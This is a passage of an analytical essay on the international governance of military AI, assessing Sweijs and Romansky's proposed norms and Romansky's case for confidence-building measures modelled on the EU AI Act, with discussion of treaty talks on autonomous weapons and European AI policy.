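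Individual criminal liability is hard to apply when a disaster results from many small faults, so Sweijs and Romansky want states to be responsible too, for preventing misuse, stopping wrongful acts and paying reparations. Bérénice Boutin, whom they cite, argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state can already be responsible before it deploys a system, if it fails to ensure that the system complies with the law while developing or buying it.

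This is a sensible approach, but the paper doesn't draw the lines that it criticises others for leaving out. It is presented as a starting point, not a full agenda. The Commission's report a year later came closer by listing duties for each stage.

A harder problem is that more specific duties would reduce the existing agreement among states. The annex lists openness to interpretation as a strength of the norm on international law because it attracts more states, but the authors propose removing some of that openness. They acknowledge that negotiators of new treaties may have to choose between wide membership and depth. The same choice applies to their own proposals, and their ratings don't show how far adoptability would fall if a norm became precise enough to verify.

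### Whether existing law is enough

Some experts think new norms are unnecessary. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises it, humanitarian law already requires armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilians, respect proportionality and take feasible precautions before each attack. States must also review the legality of new weapons before using them. On this view, more norms would dilute the discussion and divert attention and resources from applying existing rules.

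*The LLM Mirage* (2026) supports part of this position. It argues that AI fits "squarely" within humanitarian law because that law governs a tool's intended use and effects, not its hardware. An army that replaces a missile with software is still bound by the same rules.

Sweijs and Romansky accept that the law applies but answer that states must still settle how, and that norms would build on the law without changing its core. Theirs is the stronger position, because humanitarian law covers a targeting program but sets no threshold for how often the program can misidentify a bus as a troop carrier before using it becomes unlawful.

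*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) provides another example. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, but the test of directness is harder to apply when a civilian carries out a cyber operation through an AI system. Whether the participation counts as direct depends partly on how specific a goal the civilian gave the system, and no existing technical governance instrument records that.

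A legal analysis published by HCSS (2025) covers law well beyond the rules for the battlefield, including sovereignty, non-intervention, due diligence and the ban on the use of force.

The worry about dilution is still partly justified. If a voluntary guideline sets a lower standard than the law, an army could point to the guideline as proof that it behaved properly. Sweijs and Romansky's reply works only if the new norms are at least as demanding as the law they interpret.

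Governments may also call the law sufficient because they want no new limits. In an interview for Ruigrok's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (2026), Bode said that the United States first used this argument against regulation, became more open to voluntary principles under President Biden, and has since turned back towards deregulation. More detailed norms can help governments that are unsure what the law requires, but they won't persuade a government that prefers the law to stay unclear.

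States now treat the matter as unsettled, at least for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument". The conference president told AFP that this work should establish which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which ones states can regulate, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

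### The vagueness of "responsible AI"

Other critics want new rules but distrust the language of the current ones. After the first REAIM summit, Anna Nadibaidze argued in Opinio Juris' *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* that participants agreed responsibility was important but not on what it meant. This vagueness lets each state decide what counts as responsible, and encourages governments to describe their own use of AI as responsible and their rivals' as irresponsible. Nadibaidze's main concern was that voluntary declarations would let states look active while avoiding binding law.

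Sweijs and Romansky cite this criticism and agree with much of it. They complain about undefined buzzwords such as "meaningful human control", and they respond directly to the charge of vagueness by calling for red lines and duties for specific actors. Bode takes this further in the note by asking what the human is there to do. A person who must correct the system's errors needs different training and more time than one who only has to press an emergency stop.

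Their answer to the concern about binding law is weaker. They recognise that states may endorse norms just for show, but still expect the many initiatives to reinforce one another and eventually lead to treaties. Their evidence is that laying foundations first has helped states agree later. They list weapons that political authorities have restricted, from crossbows to cluster munitions, but don't trace how a voluntary norm led to any of those restrictions.

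Events since then don't clearly support Nadibaidze's fear either. The voluntary declarations had not ended the push for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, which 98 states backed in November 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States and Russia remained reluctant, but Russia, India, Israel and Türkiye had already opposed the leading proposal in early 2023, when the REAIM process had barely begun. The "responsible AI" label may give such states a convenient alternative, but it is probably not the main reason they oppose a binding instrument.

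Simmons-Edler and colleagues offer the kind of technical detail that Sweijs and Romansky asked for. They object that current frameworks state broad principles without concrete measures, and that definitions based on "full autonomy" leave out most of the systems already in use. They propose extra oversight for any system that both relies on machine learning in a way that creates risks specific to AI, such as failing in unfamiliar terrain, and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if a human approves them.

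Unlike a rule about fully autonomous weapons, this definition would cover a decision-support program that never fires a weapon. Verification would still be an obstacle, because an inspector would have to find out whether a weapon relies on machine learning, and its owner could change the software after the inspection.

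## Her case for confidence-building measures modelled on the EU AI Act

Rival states have little reason to accept precise rules on military AI when they can't tell what the others are building. In her second main paper, which she wrote alone, Romansky suggests that they start with confidence-building measures, steps states take to reduce mistrust and the risk of misreading one another. She draws lessons for these measures from the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a group of six research institutes, published the paper in May 2025 with EU funding. The funding matters because the paper recommends EU law as a model and a bigger role for the EU, although the EU doesn't endorse the contents.

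### Deadlock and uncertainty

Romansky blames the deadlock partly on the rivalry and the long debates over definitions that she and Sweijs described in 2024. She adds that nobody has settled what the talks should produce.

She traces states' caution to three sources of uncertainty. AI may shift the balance of power, for instance by letting a state with few soldiers catch up with a larger one. Because private firms lead the development of dual-use technology, governments can't easily judge how advanced another country's armed forces are or whether a company built a given system for war. Many systems are also opaque even to their developers. If one produces an unexpected output, an adversary could mistake the error for a deliberate act and respond.

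She was too pessimistic about definitions, at least for autonomous weapons. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines them, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Two kinds of measure

Confidence-building measures date from the Cold War, when states voluntarily began to exchange information about major military activities, announce them in advance and let others observe them. Romansky credits these steps with preventing miscalculation and preparing the ground for treaties, particularly between the nuclear powers.

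She sorts the measures into two kinds, drawing partly on Puscas's 2024 report for the UN disarmament institute UNIDIR, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. Capability-based measures deal with what states possess, through arms control, data exchange or verification. Behaviour-based measures deal with how states treat one another, through crisis hotlines or regular dialogue. For example, an army uses a capability-based measure when it gives its neighbours data on its drones, and a behaviour-based one when it phones them after a drone strays across the border.

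Romansky's paper doesn't fully discuss verification, but she argues that states don't strictly need it because exchanging information can build trust by itself. Whether this is true depends on whether others can check the information. If a Cold War government lied about the size of a military exercise, observers could see how many tanks turned up. Similarly, if a government says over a hotline that its drone crossed the border because of a malfunction, the neighbour can watch whether the drone turns back. But no outsider can check a statement that a targeting program passed its tests. Her claim is therefore plausible for incidents and crises but weak for promises about software quality.

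*Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, also calls confidence-building measures necessary, notably between the United States and China. But it requires more than Romansky does, because it treats trust between states as reliance backed by clear claims, evidence and accountability.

Romansky examined eight international initiatives on military AI or autonomous weapons and found that only three explicitly include confidence-building measures: the REAIM Call to Action, a 2023 declaration by the Caribbean Community, and the Belén Communiqué, which Latin American and Caribbean states issued the same year. All three emphasise behaviour-based measures. The Call to Action, for example, asks states to share lessons about reducing risk and to explain their national policies to one another.

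The count may be too low by her own evidence. Her table lists the exchange of practices as a main focus of the American-led Political Declaration of 2023, but she doesn't include the declaration among the three. Elsewhere she suggests that all eight initiatives are a kind of behaviour-based measure simply by bringing states together. If every meeting qualifies, the concept no longer helps a negotiator see what is missing.

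### The AI Act's tiers and military exclusion

The AI Act regulates uses of AI according to the harm they could do to people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission describes four tiers. The dates below are current.

| Tier | What the law requires | Examples | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable risk | Nobody may sell or use the system | Social scoring; predicting that an individual will commit a crime | February 2025; December 2026 for a new ban on "nudification" apps |
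| High risk | Risk assessment, good data, activity logs, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security | Sorting job applications; scoring exams; examining visa applications; robot-assisted surgery | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Limited or "transparency" risk | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; labelling deepfakes | Chatbots; generated images | August 2026 |
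| Minimal risk | No new duties | Spam filters; video games | |

Romansky's summary differs from the Commission's in places. For instance, she lists emotion recognition under limited risk, whereas the Commission treats it as high-risk and says the Act bans it in workplaces and schools.

She also expected the Act to be "fully implemented by 2026". Most of it became applicable on 2 August 2026, but in June the EU's member governments had approved a law postponing the high-risk rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The standards bodies had missed their deadline for the technical standards that show companies how to comply and authorities what to check, and the European Commission had warned that this put the start date at risk.

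The delay matters for her argument because the high-risk tier, which contains the rules on testing, logs and human oversight, is the part of the Act that armed forces could most usefully copy. No company has yet had to follow those rules. The delay also suggests how long it takes to turn agreed principles into technical detail, which the EU still lacked two years after passing the law.

Article 2(3) of the Act, quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, excludes AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever runs them. *Recital 24*, in the Act's preamble, bases this exclusion on the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and on the role of public international law in defence.

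The exclusion depends on use, so a system can lose it. If a company builds an image-recognition program for an army and later sells it to the police, the Act covers the police version. Verfassungsblog adds that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. An intelligence service and a police force might use the same program to search a crowd for a suspect.

### Four lessons for global talks

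Romansky's first recommendation is to put principles into practice. The Act requires developers to document their research and tests, and gives separate duties to the companies that make, import, distribute and use a system. She thinks military talks could adopt many of the Act's duties for suppliers and concentrate on those of soldiers and commanders. She finds that the Act deals to some degree with all seven areas from her 2024 paper with Sweijs. Her finding is least convincing for international law. She praises the Act for underlining states' duties under humanitarian law, but it excludes military use, so armies can't learn from it how to carry out those duties.

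She also wants negotiators to focus on risk by listing what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be before looking for remedies. When she wrote, she knew of no global initiative that worked this way. Four months later, the Global Commission moved towards this approach by ranking twelve kinds of military activity. But negotiators don't need the AI Act to learn this, because UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had already set out a roadmap that began with military uses and a classification of their risks.

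Her recommendation to involve many parties is based on how the EU prepared the Act, with an expert group to work out principles and a technology panel that connected the civilian and security discussions. Romansky borrows two terms from Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss. In "front-door regulation", companies advise governments openly through such panels. In "back-door regulation", the technology itself shapes the standards, less visibly and with more room for corporate interests. If armies mostly buy what companies already sell, the companies' design choices will become the norm, however many panels there are and whatever they recommend. Stricter purchasing rules might prevent this.

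The most ambitious proposal is an international oversight body based on information. In time it could support independent audits, explainability standards and tests of AI models, and examine states' claims about the robustness of their systems. Romansky doubts that it could punish anyone. For now she expects something smaller that offers expertise and spreads norms. UNIDIR might convene an expert panel or a scientific advisory board, though she doesn't think it could handle all of the oversight.

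Her precedent is the European AI Board, which she describes as a central body that reinforces compliance. According to the European Commission, the Board only steers and advises. The AI Office and national authorities enforce the Act, and the Office can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and fine them. The Board is therefore a good precedent for the smaller version of her proposal but not for the larger one. The larger version also depends on the verification she had set aside, because unless auditors had access to military systems, the body could do little more than repeat what governments told it.

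UNIDIR has good reasons to act as convener, including its place in the UN system and its work with both REAIM and the expert group on autonomous weapons. Romansky calls it neutral, but some governments may disagree. Puscas lists nine governments and Microsoft as the dedicated funders of UNIDIR's AI work. The nine include France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not China, Russia or the United States. Those three would probably need to fund an expert panel or have members on it before they trusted its findings.

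### An illustration with three systems

Romansky doesn't sort military systems into tiers herself. One tier might, for example, include a program that predicts when helicopters need repairs, another a tool that recommends targets, and a third AI in nuclear command.

The maintenance program looks like minimal risk, since it harms nobody directly. But if mechanics rely on it instead of inspecting gearboxes, a mistake could kill a crew, and the program starts to resemble the safety components that the Act treats as high-risk. A tier based on harm doesn't predict how secretive a government will be, since states might agree on the program's tier fairly easily and still refuse to share its data, which would reveal how many of their helicopters can fly.

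The targeting tool would be at least high-risk. The Act's duties for that tier, such as keeping logs and using good data, largely match what the Global Commission recommends for such tools. Some states would probably go further and ban any tool that picks out people by their behaviour. They could cite the civilian law, which forbids certain predictions that an individual will commit a crime, and argue that a program that scores how likely someone is to be a fighter does something similar. Others would answer that the risk is lower because a human approves every strike. The two sides would then be disagreeing about how much that approval is worth, which is the old dispute about human control.

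Most governments would put AI that authorises a nuclear launch in the prohibited tier. Romansky thinks states are converging on strict rules in this area, and she cites the understanding on human control from talks between the United States and China in 2024. Early-warning software is harder to place, and some governments would prohibit it while others would call it high-risk. A false alarm could be catastrophic, but a state that trusts its software may think that better detection makes a mistaken launch less likely.

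EU lawmakers set the risk tiers for everyone. Under an agreement between rival states, each government would classify its own systems and would be tempted to choose the lower tier. The Act also protects people from harm, whereas an army uses some of its systems to cause it. Negotiators would therefore first have to agree whether to count the risk to civilians, the risk to their own soldiers or the risk of escalation, which everyone shares. Romansky accepts that military uses are inherently high-risk and that states tolerate different amounts of risk, but she doesn't propose a way to settle who decides.

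### Whether civilian law can serve as a model

The AI Act is binding, and European institutions and national authorities enforce it. A hospital will be able to rely on a supplier's documentation because an authority can demand the records. Romansky calls these requirements capability-based confidence-building measures. But she says such measures are mostly voluntary, and the United States, China and Russia have no common authority that could demand anything from them. The Act may reduce uncertainty because authorities can enforce it, and military talks can't reproduce that enforcement.

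One of her replies is that civilian and military AI use the same techniques. Armed forces buy a lot of dual-use AI, and even a system built inside a defence ministry would use similar methods. This is a good reason to share testing methods and documentation standards, but not to copy the Act's tiers, which rank uses rather than techniques. The same facial recognition system can fall into different tiers depending on who uses it and on whom.

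She also replies that global rules don't have to be as comprehensive as the Act, and that negotiators can borrow its way of working without its contents. That makes the proposal more realistic but leaves less for the Act to contribute, because listing the risks, consulting widely and setting up an expert body are sensible steps that don't depend on a European law.

Romansky answers those who think agreement on military AI is unrealistic by citing the AI Act, which the EU's members agreed on despite unequal armed forces and different security concerns. The Act shows that 27 governments can agree on difficult technology rules, but by excluding military AI, they avoided the question that has blocked the global talks.

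In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto starts from a military precedent instead. The Vienna Document is a set of confidence- and security-building measures among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which include Russia and the United States. Members exchange information about their forces and announce large exercises. Miotto argues that states inside and outside the organisation should draw on the document for measures on military AI. It fits Romansky's aim better than the AI Act does because it was written for states that distrust one another, but it doesn't solve the verification problem.

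### Voluntary steps and the push for a treaty

In an interview three months before the paper came out, Romansky described the work on responsible AI as setting standards "not in the form of hard regulations, but as guidelines" (Militär Aktuell's *Interview with AI expert Sofia Romansky* (2025)). The Caribbean, Latin American and West African texts among her eight initiatives all go further and call for legally binding rules on autonomous weapons.

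She answers that voluntary steps can accompany binding ones and sometimes lead to them. Her survey supports the first claim, because two of the three texts that contain confidence-building measures also call for a treaty, so the states behind them evidently see no conflict. Whether voluntary steps lead to binding ones depends on governments that don't want a treaty. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But at the UN talks that November, opposition from countries including the United States and Russia left open whether any future measures would be binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Such governments could offer dialogue instead of agreeing to binding law.

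Even so, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not replace her measures, because it would probably leave out most military AI, including software that sorts intelligence or advises a headquarters. A hotline could help with an accident involving any of these systems, and rivals could set one up without first agreeing on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

### Two lessons for Europe

Romansky wants the EU and Europe's small and middle powers to take a larger part in the global talks. She cites as a precedent the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Canada, Norway, Austria and South Africa pushed through with the help of campaign groups. The precedent is awkward for her purpose because the treaty was binding from the start and the United States, Russia and China never joined. Although a coalition can set a standard without the great powers, building confidence between them requires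 their participation.

Romansky supports the EU's claim to this role with a survey in *The EU and military AI governance* (Creutz and colleagues, 2024). In the survey, 73.2 per cent of stakeholders thought the EU willing to form a coalition for regulating military AI, and only 50.8 per cent thought it able to. She treats the figures as recognition of the EU's legitimacy, but they measure opinions of its willingness and capacity. Creutz and colleagues doubt that global rules are within easy reach, and they expect coalitions to form around different models of governance, which may overlap or clash.

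The other lesson is that the EU should align its civilian and military AI policies. The European Parliament has called for a total ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Austria supports one, while France stresses that AI matters for Europe's strategic autonomy. Governments regularly use a treaty exemption for national security to keep defence matters out of EU rules. Santopinto notes in *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons* that the EU formally has no competence in military AI. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) proposes a more limited remedy, an EU-wide framework with common criteria for classifying AI that has potential security or defence uses. That would at least give companies and governments a common definition of dual-use systems, though member states would still decide how their armies use them.

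Romansky returned to European AI policy in November 2025, in a joint analysis with her HCSS colleague Jesse Kommandeur. It appeared in *The Draghi Report Revisited* (Stoop and Kwak, 2025), a collection that follows up Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. It is mostly about the civilian economy, and HCSS published the two analysts' answers separately.

Romansky saw a "decisive shift" in EU policy from regulation towards growth. She cited at least 15 "AI Factories" (shared centres for computing and research) and a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment. She also listed obstacles: a fragmented market, dependence on foreign chips, cloud services and models, and national authorities that often lack the expertise to enforce the AI Act. The lack of expertise is also a problem for her own proposal. If European authorities can't find enough specialists to supervise civilian AI,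 an international body for military AI will struggle even more, because its specialists will need the same skills and the trust of rival armed forces.

Kommandeur focused more on how far Europe had fallen behind in AI. Only about 13.5 per cent of EU businesses used AI in 2024, and Europe produced three notable models that year, compared with 40 in the United States. He wondered how much European values would count in a world where power matters more than norms.

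Both wanted Europe to apply AI in industries where it already has expertise and data. Romansky named manufacturing, renewable energy and healthcare, and asked for more "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies and authorities test systems together. She would measure success the following year by whether the AI Factories were running. The EU has since given national authorities more time to set up sandboxes, until August 2027, in the same law that delayed the high-risk rules.
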